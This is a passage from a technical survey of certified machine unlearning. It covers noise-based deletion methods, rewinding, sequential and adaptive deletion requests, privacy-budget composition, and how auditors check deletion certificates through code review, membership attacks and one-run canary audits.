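Accuracy collapses because the noise is much larger than the gradient steps. In the last step, two clipped gradients can point in opposite directions and move the two models 2ηC₁ apart, with no later step to bring them closer. The noise must therefore satisfy ν ≥ 2ηC₁/μ, with or without weight decay. Noise of size ν in each of d parameters has a total length of about ν√d, while the gradient moves the model by at most ηC₁. The noise in every step is therefore at least about 2√d/μ times as long as the gradient's contribution.

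| Parameters | Minimum ratio of noise to gradient step at μ = 0.268 |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 470 |
| 20,000 | 1,060 |
| 4.4 million | 15,600 |
| 1 billion | 236,000 |

A smaller step size or clipping length does not change this ratio, because it shrinks both lengths by the same factor. The noisy steps cannot repair the model while they run, so the operator has to rely on the fine-tuning afterwards.

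The ratio overstates the harm in one respect, because noise does the most damage in directions where the training error curves steeply. If a billion-parameter model has strong curvature in only a few thousand directions, small noise in the other directions does little damage. The certificate does not guarantee this, though, and the argument fails when the noise is much larger than the parameters.

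For a large model, the more promising approach is to limit how many parameters need noise. An operator who starts from a public model and trains only a small head or adapter on private records has to add noise only to that part. This works only if the deleted record was never used to build the public model and the private training left every other parameter unchanged. If private training changed all the parameters, freezing most of them at deletion time leaves the record's influence in the frozen ones.

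The networks in these experiments are image classifiers, not language models. Koloskova and colleagues describe language-model deletion as a largely separate line of research. Researchers in that area try to remove topics, such as Harry Potter, and often change the model's internal representations without a formal guarantee about particular records.

### Why a worst-case start gives no advantage over retraining

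Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, identify a deeper problem with clipping the model to a fixed length. The resulting guarantee holds for any two starting models, including one with random parameters. If deletion followed by fine-tuning produces a good model from the trained parameters, it must therefore produce one almost as good from random parameters. The same procedure could then retrain from scratch equally fast, without the old model.

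Suppose the procedure fails to reach its target accuracy in 1% of runs that start from the trained model. From any other starting point, it then fails in at most 2.0% of runs at μ = 0.268, and in at most 18% even at μ = √2, the value in the published experiments.

So the 23 epochs in the earlier table are hard to attribute to knowledge kept from the old model, although Koloskova and colleagues suggest that the network recovers useful information still stored in it. In their plotted run, weight decay halves the old parameters 30 times, leaving a remnant of length at most 0.00000002 in noise of length about 40. More likely, the noisy steps happen to produce a better starting point than the one used for retraining. Dolgova and Stich present their argument as a tension, not a strict impossibility, because retraining to a slightly weaker standard might take much less time.

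One proposal replaces the worst-case bound 2C₀ with a bound Δ on the actual distance between the trained model and a retrained one. These models are usually much closer than the worst case allows, so less noise is needed and the old model can keep its advantage. The certificate then depends on Δ, and δ must include any probability that the true distance exceeds Δ.

Δ is estimated by training ten pairs of models with and without a sample of the data, using the same random seeds and data order in each pair. Ten pairs are far too few for a small δ. If the distance between the two models exceeds Δ in none of the ten pairs, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that it will exceed Δ in fewer than 26% of future pairs. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 pairs. Theoretical bounds on Δ exist for some shallow networks but not for networks in general. An operator who later finds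 that Δ was too low need not repeat the deletion, because doubling Δ at most doubles μ for the same run.

### Adding noise to one subspace at a time

To reduce the collapse in accuracy, Dolgova and Stich split the parameter space into k perpendicular subspaces. The operator applies the noisy, clipped steps to one subspace at a time while holding the others fixed, then updates the whole model with ordinary fine-tuning. If the subspaces have equal dimension, each noise draw is shorter by a factor of √k, or half as long for k = 4.

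The same ν gives the same guarantee. The squared gaps in the perpendicular subspaces add up to the squared gap of the whole model, and μ² adds up the same way. If the operator divides the clipping length C₁ by √k in each of the k subspaces, the total μ is no higher than before, even if the gap is uneven across them. Every parameter still receives its full share of noise by the end. The method presumably helps because the active subspace can adjust while the rest of the network still works.

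The largest improvement came on ViT-Tiny, a small pretrained image model, when 10% of CIFAR-10 was deleted. Ordinary noisy fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps did not restore it. With four subspaces and ε = 50, accuracy fell to 42% and then recovered to 89.9%. Varying the number of subspaces from 2 to 32 barely changed the final result. Another test deleted a whole class from the training data of a digit classifier with 4.4 million parameters, at ε = 75. Test accuracy ended at 14% with the ordinary method, 88% with the new one and 89% with retraining.

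These guarantees are too weak to offer meaningful protection. The tightest budget for ViT-Tiny was ε = 30, which corresponds to μ ≈ 4.3 in the paper's accounting and allows an attacker to detect 98% of deletions at a 1% false alarm rate. For ResNet-18 the budget was ε = 165,000. Deletion took less than a minute, compared with 44 minutes for retraining, and a simple attack classified every deleted image as not used in training. However, that result covers only one attack, and the certificate provides no further assurance. The experiments show that spreading the noise over subspaces preserves accuracy better at the same budget, but they don't show this at budgets small enough to give a useful guarantee.

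### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

The distance between the trained and retrained models grows during training. In the calibration runs of Dolgova and Stich, accuracy was often already high while the distance was still small, so an earlier checkpoint can be a better starting point. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) is based on this idea. The operator trains for T steps without noise, saves the parameters from step T − K, and adds one noise draw to the final model before releasing it. After a deletion request, the operator returns to the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retained set, and adds a new noise draw. Without a saved checkpoint, the operator can reconstruct one by solving an equation for each earlier step, provided the step size is below 1/M.

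The reference is a retrained model with the same final noise, which is why the original model needs noise too.

Suppose the request covers m of n records and every gradient has length at most L. Up to the checkpoint, the original and retrained runs drift apart. In the last K steps both use only retained data, but those steps can still magnify the gap. Its final size is at most

D = (2mL/(Mn)) · ((1 + ηMn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηM)^K,

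and one noise draw gives μ = D/ν. Mu and Klabjan use the older textbook rule instead, which needs about 30% more noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

The table evaluates D for L = M = 1, η = 0.01 and the deletion of 1% of the data.

| Share of training repeated | D for T = 100 | D for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.035 | 463 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 438 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 268 |
| 99% | 0.0005 | 40 |

Rewinding works well when ηMT is around 1. In the longer training run, repeating half the training reduces the bound by only about 5%, because the remaining steps can greatly magnify even a small gap.

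Mu and Klabjan tested the method on hospital records and on photographs of 100 celebrities, deleting all the data of randomly chosen people. With the photographs, repeating 51% of training took 0.74 hours, compared with 1.47 hours for the full run. The resulting model was 23 to 36 percentage points more accurate than one produced by a competing certified method based on a Newton step. But they set δ to 0.1, which would permit a procedure that publishes the deleted record in one run out of ten. They also estimated L and M from samples, and they trained with mini-batches and a shrinking step size, while the theorem assumes full batches and a constant step size.

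Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend the proof to mini-batches. They bound only the average distance between the two runs over the random choice of batches. They turn this bound into a guarantee using Markov's inequality, by which the distance exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The noise therefore grows by a factor of 1/δ, which is 100,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Mu and Klabjan also compare rewinding with descending, which continues training the final model on the retained data, as in Descent-to-Delete. Researchers often use descending without noise as a baseline called fine-tuning. Mu and Klabjan can certify descending with mini-batches only for strongly convex losses, where it needs less noise than rewinding because every run approaches the same minimum. A neural network's loss has no single minimum that every run approaches.

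The experiments compare rewinding and descending without noise, so they test the direction in which each method moves the model, not the certificates. On the hospital records, rewinding moved the model towards the retrained one, and accuracy fell on the deleted data but not on the rest. Descending moved the model away from both the original and the retrained one and improved accuracy even on the deleted data. On the photographs, descending barely changed the model, probably because the gradient was already almost zero. Rewinding lowered accuracy on the deleted photographs but did not bring the parameters noticeably closer to those of the retrained model.

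## Handling repeated deletion requests

The operator of a model in continued use receives deletion requests one after another and releases a new version after each. A certificate for a single release does not limit what someone can learn from all the versions together.

Suppose each of ten updated models differs from its retrained counterpart by the same small shift, and fresh noise gives each release μ = 0.268, or ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An observer who knows the candidate datasets can subtract the retrained parameters from each release and average the ten results. Averaging leaves the shift unchanged but divides the noise's standard deviation by √10, so for this observer μ rises to about 0.85, or ε ≈ 3.6 at the same δ.

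Errors can also build up in the models themselves when each update starts from the model the last one produced, because that model's error carries over. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses this for Newton updates in models with about as many parameters as records.

### Requests that depend on earlier models

People may decide what to delete after seeing a model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung et al., 2021) gives the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, many of whom then ask for deletion. Most deletion guarantees assume that requests do not depend on released models, and they can fail completely when requests do.

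Gupta and colleagues show this with the sharding method, which splits the data at random and retrains only the shards that held a deleted record. Suppose 900 distinct records, each stored twice, are split among three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for records in its shard and "unknown" for all others. The prediction is the majority output of the three models. A record gets the right label only if its two copies are in different shards, which happens with probability 2/3, so the prediction is right for about 600 records.

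Someone who sees these predictions asks the operator to delete exactly those 600. Each of the remaining 300 has both copies in one shard, so the vote is wrong on all of them. Full retraining would assign the copies to new shards, and the vote would be right on about 200.

This method is exact (ε = 0) for requests fixed in advance. Here an observer can tell from the accuracy which procedure the operator used. Gupta and colleagues prove that no ε, however large, gives a valid guarantee if δ and the allowed failure probability over request sequences are both below 1/4.

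They also attacked sharded neural networks on three image datasets. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose network was most confident in the correct label, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. The networks for those shards became less accurate than the others more than 50% of the time. After full retraining, this would be expected exactly 50% of the time.

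These attacks work because the released models reveal random choices made during training. According to Gupta and colleagues, methods that are deterministic, or that draw their randomness only after the request, are safe from them. They prove that for other methods, a guarantee for fixed requests carries over to adaptive ones if everything the operator publishes is differentially private with respect to the random choices. The constants in this result are too large for most realistic settings. In their image experiments, modest gradient noise stopped their attack, but a different attack might still succeed.

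*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that definitions for non-adaptive requests remain popular. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives an alternative that describes a requester by how many earlier releases they can see and how many records they can change at a time.

Adaptive requests, which depend on earlier models, can leak information even if the operator retrains exactly every time. Suppose the first model reveals whether Anna has a certain disease. Bob and Carol agree that Bob will delete his record if she does, and Carol will delete hers if she does not. Anna then deletes her own record. Anyone who knows of the agreement and can tell from the final model whether Bob's or Carol's record is missing learns whether Anna has the disease. A certificate that uses retraining as its reference does not cover this leak, because the retrained model leaks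 the same information.

### One budget for the whole series

GDP composition can cover a whole series, including adaptive requests. At release t, the operator takes all earlier requests and releases as given and proves that the new model is μ_t-GDP relative to the reference model with the same history. If

Σ μ_t² ≤ μ²

in every history that could occur, the whole series is μ-GDP. Smith and Thakurta's theorem allows each μ_t to depend on earlier releases. The reference is itself a series, in which people respond to the reference models by the same rule, so the two series may involve different requests.

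Splitting a budget of μ = 0.268 equally over ten releases gives each 0.268/√10 ≈ 0.085, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.28 per release at δ = 10⁻⁵. Noise is inversely proportional to μ, so each release needs 3.16 times as much noise as a single release using the whole budget. In the earlier worked example with ten deletion steps, the step noise for the first deletion rises from 0.071 to 0.224. With a hundred releases, the noise increases by a factor of 10.

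The shares do not have to be equal. With a privacy filter like that of Koskela and colleagues, the operator also does not have to know the number of releases in advance.

### Fresh noise or a random walk

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, apply this rule to deletion by one Newton step. The operator keeps the original fit and, after every request, takes a single step from it towards the minimum for the records that remain. Starting from the latest model instead may be more accurate, but for M single-record deletions it multiplies the work of computing second derivatives by a factor of order M. (M is the maximum number of deletions here, not a curvature.)

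Let e_t be the difference between the Newton result and the exactly retrained parameters at release t. With fresh noise, the operator adds an independent noise draw with standard deviation ν_t to each release. This draw must hide the whole error e_t, so μ_t = ‖e_t‖/ν_t.

With a random walk, each release keeps all the earlier noise and adds one new draw. An observer who subtracts the previous release from the new one removes both the old noise and the old error. The new draw therefore only has to mask the change in the error, so μ_t = ‖e_t − e_{t−1}‖/ν_t.

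The change in error from one deletion to the next is much smaller than the error itself. A Newton step's error grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, and that distance grows with the number of deletions. The bound on the error after m deletions is therefore Cm² for some constant C, and the m-th deletion adds about C(2m − 1). After ten deletions the error can be 100C, but the tenth deletion adds at most about 19C.

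Because the draws in a random walk accumulate, a fair comparison uses the largest total noise variance in any release. For fresh noise, the best plan uses the same variance in every release, Σ‖e_t‖²/μ², with each ‖e_t‖ replaced by its bound. For ten deletions, this plan assigns 39% of the squared budget to the last release. For the random walk, the best plan makes each draw's variance proportional to the bound on that increment, so the total variance is the square of the sum of these bounds, divided by μ². For ten deletions, the increment bounds are proportional to 1, 3, …, 19. These sum to 100, which is the bound on the final error in the same units, so the total variance equals the variance needed to hide only the final error.

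The table gives the largest variance relative to a single release after all the deletions, using these leading terms.

| Method | 10 deletions | 100 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh noise, best split of the budget | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Fresh noise, equal split | 10 | 100 |

Kuang and Xia prove that, for large M, fresh noise needs about M/5 times the variance required for a single release, while the random walk needs, to leading order, no more variance than a single release. They reduce the noise further with tighter bounds derived from the deleted records' gradients and second derivatives.

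The optimality results assume that each request deletes one record and that the operator fixes the covariance of all the Gaussian noise before the first release. Among such designs, fresh noise has the smallest possible maximum variance if only bounds on the errors are known, and the random walk does if bounds on the increments are known. With both kinds of bound, the random walk is optimal to leading order. If the random walk instead adapts its noise to the deleted records, its variance is at most a constant factor larger than that of the best fixed design, and on some datasets it is smaller by a factor of order (log M)². The best adaptive design is unknown.

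The assumptions about the loss and the data resemble those Pandey and colleagues make for a single request, but the number of parameters is fixed. M must be small compared with n, even after n is divided by powers of log n. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, Kuang and Xia give formulas for computing valid constants from the data, so an operator can use the method in an actual certificate.

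The random walk does not hide the deleted record from someone who has the previous model. Even in the reference series, where the models are exactly retrained and have the same kind of noise, the difference between two models shows what the deletion changed. One record's effect on the parameters is of order 1/n, while each draw in the random walk is at most of order M^1.5/n², ignoring logarithms. The draw is therefore too small to hide that effect if M is well below n^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million records.

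Comparing successive releases of a model can let an attacker reconstruct deleted data, so *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) assumes that the operator withdraws each model when the next one appears. However, an operator cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

### Simulations and credit data

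Kuang and Xia tested both methods on logistic regressions with four parameters, setting μ = 1 for the whole series of deletions. They used 1,000 to 128,000 records and 15 to 178 deletions, and repeated each setting 100 times. The random walk gave smaller errors than fresh noise throughout, both when the deletion order was fixed and when each request depended on the previous release.

The gap widened when the number of deletions grew almost in proportion to the dataset. As deletions increased from 46 among 2,000 records to 1,974 among 128,000, the largest noise variance rose from 0.090 to 0.198 with fresh noise but fell from 0.011 to 0.00056 with the random walk. In the largest case, the standard deviation per parameter is about 0.44 with fresh noise and 0.024 with the random walk. The true parameter vector has length 1, so fresh noise is about as large as a typical coefficient. At μ = 0.268,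 both standard deviations would be 3.7 times as large, and only the random walk would still give usable parameters.

They also predicted credit card defaults from five features, with 24,000 training records, 6,000 test records and 16 deletions. The random walk again had smaller errors in the parameters, predictions and losses. The version with tighter bounds had the smallest errors throughout. By the leading terms above, fresh noise needs about 3.7 times the variance of the random walk for 16 deletions.

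The 16 credit updates took about 5 milliseconds in total, or 6 with the tighter bounds, compared with 22 for exact retraining. For the 1,974 deletions, the updates took 0.05 seconds and exact retraining took 17. Models this small can be retrained quickly without a shortcut, so the experiments are useful mainly for comparing the noise. The theory does not yet cover models whose size grows with the dataset, where retraining takes a lot of computation.

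### Sequential requests in Langevin unlearning

Langevin unlearning handles a new request by running more noisy steps from the current model on the remaining data. Chien and colleagues bound the Rényi divergence between the result and a model retrained without any of the records deleted so far. Let D_s(ρ) be this bound at order ρ after s requests, and D₀(ρ) the bound between models trained on neighbouring datasets. Then

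D_{s+1}(ρ) ≤ q · (ρ − ½)/(ρ − 1) · (D₀(2ρ) + D_s(2ρ)),

where the factor q, below 1, comes from the new deletion steps.

The order doubles with each request because Rényi divergence does not obey the ordinary triangle inequality. A bound at order 10 after ten requests depends on D₀ at order 5,120. D₀ is proportional to the order, so it is 512 times as large as at order 10, and deletion steps reduce it 512 times more slowly. In a test with 100 deletions, the method took 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete when the operator deleted 20 records at a time, but it could take more steps than Descent-to-Delete when the operator deleted 5 at a time.

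The mini-batch version tracks the distance between the two runs, which does obey the triangle inequality. If Z is the gap that one record can cause in training, Chien and colleagues show that the gap before the deletion steps for the next request is at most

Z_{s+1} = c^(Kn/b) · Z_s + Z,

up to the diameter of the set that contains the parameters. Here K counts passes over the data, n is the number of records and b the batch size. In the earlier example, Z is 0.021 and one pass shrinks the gap by 9.5%. With one pass per request, the gap before deletion reaches 0.14 by the tenth request and levels off at 0.22. To keep the guarantee of the first deletion at the same noise level, the operator needs eight passes for every later request.

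In the 100-deletion test at ε = 1, this version reached similar accuracy to the earlier methods with about 10% as many passes when using full batches and 2% as many when using batches of 128. Even at ε = 0.01, it needed at most one pass per request with batches of 32.

Both analyses certify only the latest model, not the series of models, and assume that deletion requests do not depend on earlier releases. Chien and colleagues expect they could extend the method to adaptive requests, because the operator keeps no secret noise-free model, but they leave the proof to future work.

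### Certificates based on individual records

The certificates that Benarroch and colleagues compute from a record's own gradients cover only one deletion request. After the first deletion, the model contains random noise, so the operator can no longer add logged gradient lengths to the running totals g. The information revealed by the noise levels also accumulates over a series of requests.

Composition suggests a partial solution for training without noise. The operator keeps the original model secret, restarts from it after every request, and runs K steps with fresh noise on the remaining records. Given the history, the single-request certificate then holds for each release and covers the whole group deleted so far, and the squares of μ_t add up as before.

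The noise grows quickly, however. If the ten records in the worked example all pull the model in the same direction, the gaps are g, 2g and so on up to 10g. Using the same noise level for all ten releases then requires √385 ≈ 19.6 times the noise for a single request, or about 1.4 instead of 0.071. The operator also has to keep a model that still contains the deleted records' influence, which some definitions of deletion forbid.

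The counterfactual method of Benarroch and colleagues does not require keeping a model secret. It compares the result of each request with a reference run that has the same series of training and deletions, except that the group now leaving was never in the data. Earlier deletions occur in both runs, so they are not counted again. If each step contracts distances by a factor c, then however many requests came before, one record can cause a difference of at most s/(1 − c) between the runs, where s bounds its effect in a single step. For s = 0.001 and c = 0.99, this bound is 0.1. The noise needed for groups of a given size therefore stays bounded, even with a fixed number of steps per request.

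This method uses the group's size and one gradient bound for all records, so it loses the benefit of individual sensitivities. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that requests do not depend on released models or on each other. If the members of an organisation leave together, the operator must treat them as one group or certify their requests jointly. After several requests, each group has its own certificate, and these do not combine into a certificate for everyone who has left. The conversion from ε and δ is also loose. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it requires μ ≈ 0.204 instead of 0.268, which means adding 31% more noise.

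On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the method needed fewer deletion steps than existing sequential methods and was more accurate than private training, especially when group sizes varied. Simulated attacks showed that separate certificates may fail to protect people whose requests depend on each other.

### When to retrain and start a new budget

The operator should retrain when the next release would exceed the budget or would need so much noise that it would no longer be useful. Kuang and Xia retrain when a request would bring the total number of deletions above M. Guo and colleagues keep a running bound on the leftover gradient and retrain when it exceeds what their noise can hide.

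For the sharding method, the budget limits how much the predictions reveal about the random split. Gupta and colleagues allow ε²/(8ε′² ln(1/δ)) predictions between retrainings, where ε′ is the privacy loss per prediction. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit is only 27 predictions. Retraining restores the budget only if the operator draws a new random split.

Retraining does not erase what earlier releases revealed. A record deleted before the retraining remains covered by the old budget, because the new models do not use it. But someone who saved every model can combine the evidence from all periods to test whether the operator took a shortcut in any of them. After four periods with a budget of 0.268 each, the bound for this test is 0.536.

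The operator should also compare how much computation deletion and retraining require. In the worked example, training takes 100 steps and each deletion takes 10, so ten separate deletions take as many steps as one full retraining. If the law or contract allows the requests to wait, the operator can collect all ten and retrain once, which adds no deletion noise and uses none of the budget.

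## Checking a deletion certificate

To recompute the μ on a certificate, a recipient needs the reference procedure, the step size, the contraction factor c, the step sensitivities, the step noise, and the numbers of steps T and K. If the operator trained without noise, one running total for the deleted record can replace the list of sensitivities. A recipient who is given only ε and δ cannot check the calculation.

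Repeating the calculation reveals arithmetic errors, but not whether the code meets the calculation's assumptions. The table shows how five ways of violating those assumptions would affect the earlier worked example, where ten deletion steps with a noise of 0.071 give μ = 0.268.

| Fault | Bound on μ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.268 |
| The gradient steps do not contract (c is 1 instead of 0.99) | 0.45 |
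| The operator also releases the model from the first deletion step | 0.89 |
| The code uses the variance, 0.005, as the standard deviation | 3.8 |
| The code adds the noise to the gradient before multiplying by η = 0.001 | 268 |
| An attacker knows the seed of the noise generator | no finite bound |

### Comparing the code with the calculation

The certificate should name its reference procedure, because "certified unlearning" can refer to guarantees that use different ones. Mu and Klabjan consider the pipeline comparison weaker than comparison with a retrained model. A certificate that names retraining as its reference is normally valid only if the original training also included noise.

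With a step size of η = 0.01 and a smallest curvature of m = 1, the claimed contraction factor c = 0.99 is correct only if the largest curvature M is at most 199. At M = 250, each step stretches distances in the direction of largest curvature by a factor of 1.5. To test c, an auditor can apply one noiseless step to two parameter vectors and divide their distance after the step by their distance before it. A single ratio above c refutes the claim, but ratios below c do not prove it, because another pair of vectors might give a ratio above c. Bounds that use contraction also assume plain gradient steps, so they do not cover a run whose configuration file specifies momentum.

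The code has to clip each example's gradient before adding the gradients. Deep-learning libraries often clip the combined gradient of a batch instead, which stabilises training but does little to limit one record's effect. A record with a huge gradient can reverse the direction of the clipped average, moving it by up to 2C, where C is the clipping length. Clipping each example would limit the change to C/b in a batch of b records. With b = 100, the true sensitivity could therefore be 200 times what the certificate assumes. An auditor can detect this fault by inserting a test record with an enormous gradient and measuring how much it changes one noiseless step.

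To measure the noise, the auditor starts from a saved model, reruns one step without noise, and subtracts the result from the model the operator saved after that step. The difference is ν_k ξ_k, so the standard deviation of its entries should be ν_k. With 10,000 parameters, one step is usually enough to estimate ν_k to within about 1%, which makes mistakes in the units easy to find.

An auditor can detect the wrong sampling scheme from a log of batch sizes. Under Poisson sampling with 10,000 records and p = 0.01, batches contain 100 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If every batch in the log contains exactly 100, the code used another scheme and a Poisson accountant's result does not apply. Mu and Klabjan, for example, analyse fixed-size batches drawn with replacement, so a batch can contain the same record twice.

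A bound that covers only the final model holds only if no outsider saw the intermediate models. The auditor should ask who could read the training directory and whether backups went to another company. Accuracy figures published during the run also count as disclosures, because they depend on the intermediate models.

The noise protects the record only as long as nobody can reproduce the noise. Many training scripts fix the random seed so that results are repeatable, and store it in a configuration file next to the model. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it. Two ordinary runs of the deletion code on the same inputs should therefore give different models. The random number generator should be cryptographic, since someone who sees enough output from a generator made for simulations may be able to predict the rest.

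### Copies outside the certificate

A certificate does not cover files made before the deletion, such as the noiseless checkpoint that Mu and Klabjan's rewinding method saves.

The optimiser's internal state can carry the deleted record's influence into the deletion steps. Momentum, for example, keeps a running average of past gradients. If an old gradient keeps 90% of its weight at each step, about 35% of that weight remains after ten deletion steps. The proofs require that the deletion steps don't use the record, so the operator has to reset the state first.

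Stored statistics cause a similar problem. Many pipelines rescale their inputs by averages over the training set. Unless the operator recomputes these averages without the deleted record, every retained example still depends slightly on that record after rescaling. The operator should also delete the record's running total, because it shows how strongly the record influenced training.

Models derived from the old model are easy to overlook. Customers may have fine-tuned it, and engineers may have compressed it for phones or trained a smaller model on its answers. The operator has to list these models and delete, rebuild or certify each one.

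### Testing the certificate with an attack

An auditor can also test the outcome. The auditor runs the pipeline many times with the record, deleting it each time, and many times without it. An attack then guesses which kind of run produced each model. If the attack has a false positive rate of α and a false negative rate of β, μ-GDP requires β ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) − μ). Solving for μ gives

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1−α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

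If the attack detects the record in 5% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate, the miss rate β is 0.95, and μ is at least 2.326 − 1.645 = 0.68. A certificate of μ = 0.268 would allow detection in at most 2.0% of cases at the same false alarm rate.

The measured rates are only estimates, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error. If 1,000 models of each kind produce 10 false alarms and 50 detections, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.83% and the true detection rate as low as 3.73%, with 97.5% confidence in each limit. Together these limits give μ ≥ 0.31 with 95% confidence, which still refutes the certificate. With 100 models of each kind, 1 false alarm and 5 detections, the same calculation gives no positive lower bound on μ. The auditor must choose the attack and its threshold beforehand, using other models, because picking the best threshold afterwards exaggerates the result.

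A threshold nearer the middle of the attack's scores needs fewer models. If the scores follow two bell curves whose means are 0.68 standard deviations apart, a threshold with a 37% false alarm rate detects 63% of deletions. With 200 models of each kind, these rates give μ ≥ 0.32.

A certificate stated in μ is easier to refute than the (ε, δ) pair that follows from it. The result from 1,000 models only shows that ε is at least ln(3.73/1.83) ≈ 0.71, so it does not refute a claim of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

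A failed attack does not show that μ is small, because the formula gives only a lower bound. Random guessing gives μ ≥ 0 even for a model that contains the whole record. The rates are also defined over repeated runs of the procedure, so someone who has only one finished model and cannot run the code cannot measure them directly.

### Audits with a single training run

Training a thousand models often takes too much compute. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead tests many records at once. The auditor prepares test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it enters the training set. After one training run, the auditor uses an attack to guess the coin flips. Under a guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e/(e + 1) ≈ 73%, so too many correct guesses refute the guarantee. When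 δ is positive, the calculation must allow for an extra failure probability that grows with the number of canaries, which weakens the bound.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, avoid this loss by testing the whole trade-off function. They bound the probability of each number of correct guesses and reject the claimed function if the observed number is too unlikely. The table shows their results for a single Gaussian release, with ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

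| True μ | Canaries | True ε | Bound from the earlier method | Bound from the trade-off function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 9.99 | 4.99 | 8.16 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 4.37 | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| 0.25 | 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

At a true μ of 1, these bounds correspond to about 0.85 with the new method and 0.64 with the earlier one. The calculation assumes that the best possible attacker makes its average number of correct guesses, so a real attack would usually do worse.

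Mahloujifar and colleagues also audited an image classifier, using 5,000 canaries with specially constructed gradients. The attack had access to every intermediate model, so it tested the guarantee for releasing all of them. The new method again gave higher bounds than the earlier one. The canaries lowered test accuracy from 80% to 77%, which is a reason to audit a separate run rather than the model the operator will release.

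Researchers disagree about how tight such audits can be. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report tight results for several private algorithms, also using trade-off functions. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out that one-run bounds are valid but do not always approach the true value, however many canaries the auditor uses. One-run audits can still find real errors, such as the bug in implementations of private algorithms described in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025).

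In all these audits, the auditor must randomly choose which records enter training, which is impossible once a model has been trained. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a framework without this requirement.

### Audits of deletion methods

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) adapt the canary method to deletion. They set aside a pool of training batches, train on a random half of the pool together with the retained data, and then delete that half. An attack uses the resulting model to guess which batches were deleted and which were never used in training. They repeat this over 10 to 500 runs and convert the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

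The tests used a small image network and a pool of 4,500 images. Uncertified fine-tuning on the retained data gave ε ≥ 81.5. A noisy Newton-type update, whose proof covers only convex losses, gave the highest bound, ε ≥ 142.5. The bound applies to deleting about 2,250 images together, so it does not mean that an attacker could detect any one of them with near certainty.

The certified methods did much better. Rewinding gave low bounds at strict settings, and the model-clipping method of Koloskova and colleagues gave bounds of about 0 even where the claimed ε was 100,000. An ε that large guarantees nothing in practice, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues suggest that either the method deletes far better than its proof shows or the attack was too weak to detect the remaining influence. An audit this insensitive could easily miss noise that is five times too low.

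This test also assumes δ = 0, which Gaussian noise never satisfies, so even a very high bound does not strictly refute a certificate stated in μ or one with a positive δ. For simple convex problems, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used the pipeline comparison and audited at the certificate's own δ, and their bounds came much closer to the certified ε. An audit based on trade-off functions might do the same for neural networks.

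The number of runs matters as much as the quality of the attack. With ten runs, the baseline audit returned a bound of zero even if the attack made no mistakes, because the confidence intervals were so wide.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that weak attacks had made many uncertified deletion methods look safer than they were. Attacks designed for deletion succeeded more often than standard membership attacks, which do not account for the deletion step. Many of the methods also made it easier to detect the records of people who had not asked for deletion. An auditor should therefore attack individual records, including unusual ones, rather than rely on an average over all records.

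### Why the parameters cannot prove deletion

An operator might offer a training log as proof of deletion. The log lists the model before and after each step and the batch used, and a verifier recomputes each step and checks that the results match. Thudi and colleagues showed that an operator can forge such a log. The operator replaces each batch that contained the deleted record with one that doesn't contain it but has almost the same average gradient. For example, if each gradient is a single number, a batch with gradients 1 and 3 has the same average as one with gradients 2 and 2. The forged log describes a run that never used the record but ends in exactly the same model, so the operator can claim a deletion without changing the model.

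Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion is a property of the procedure, not of the parameters. This does not undermine the mathematics of a certificate, which already concerns a procedure. However, the certificate is useful only if the operator ran that procedure, and Thudi and colleagues say that certified methods need a separate check that the operator did so.

Forging is harder in practice than in theory. Recomputing a step on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so a verifier has to tolerate small errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these errors for several types of network and found that the errors from existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a tight tolerance would catch those forgeries. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that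 finding an exact forgery from valid data is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

These results do not carry over directly to noisy gradient descent. If the verifier does not know the noise draws, the operator can choose any batch and explain the whole difference as noise, by setting

ξ_k = (θ(k+1) − φ_k(θ(k)))/ν_k.

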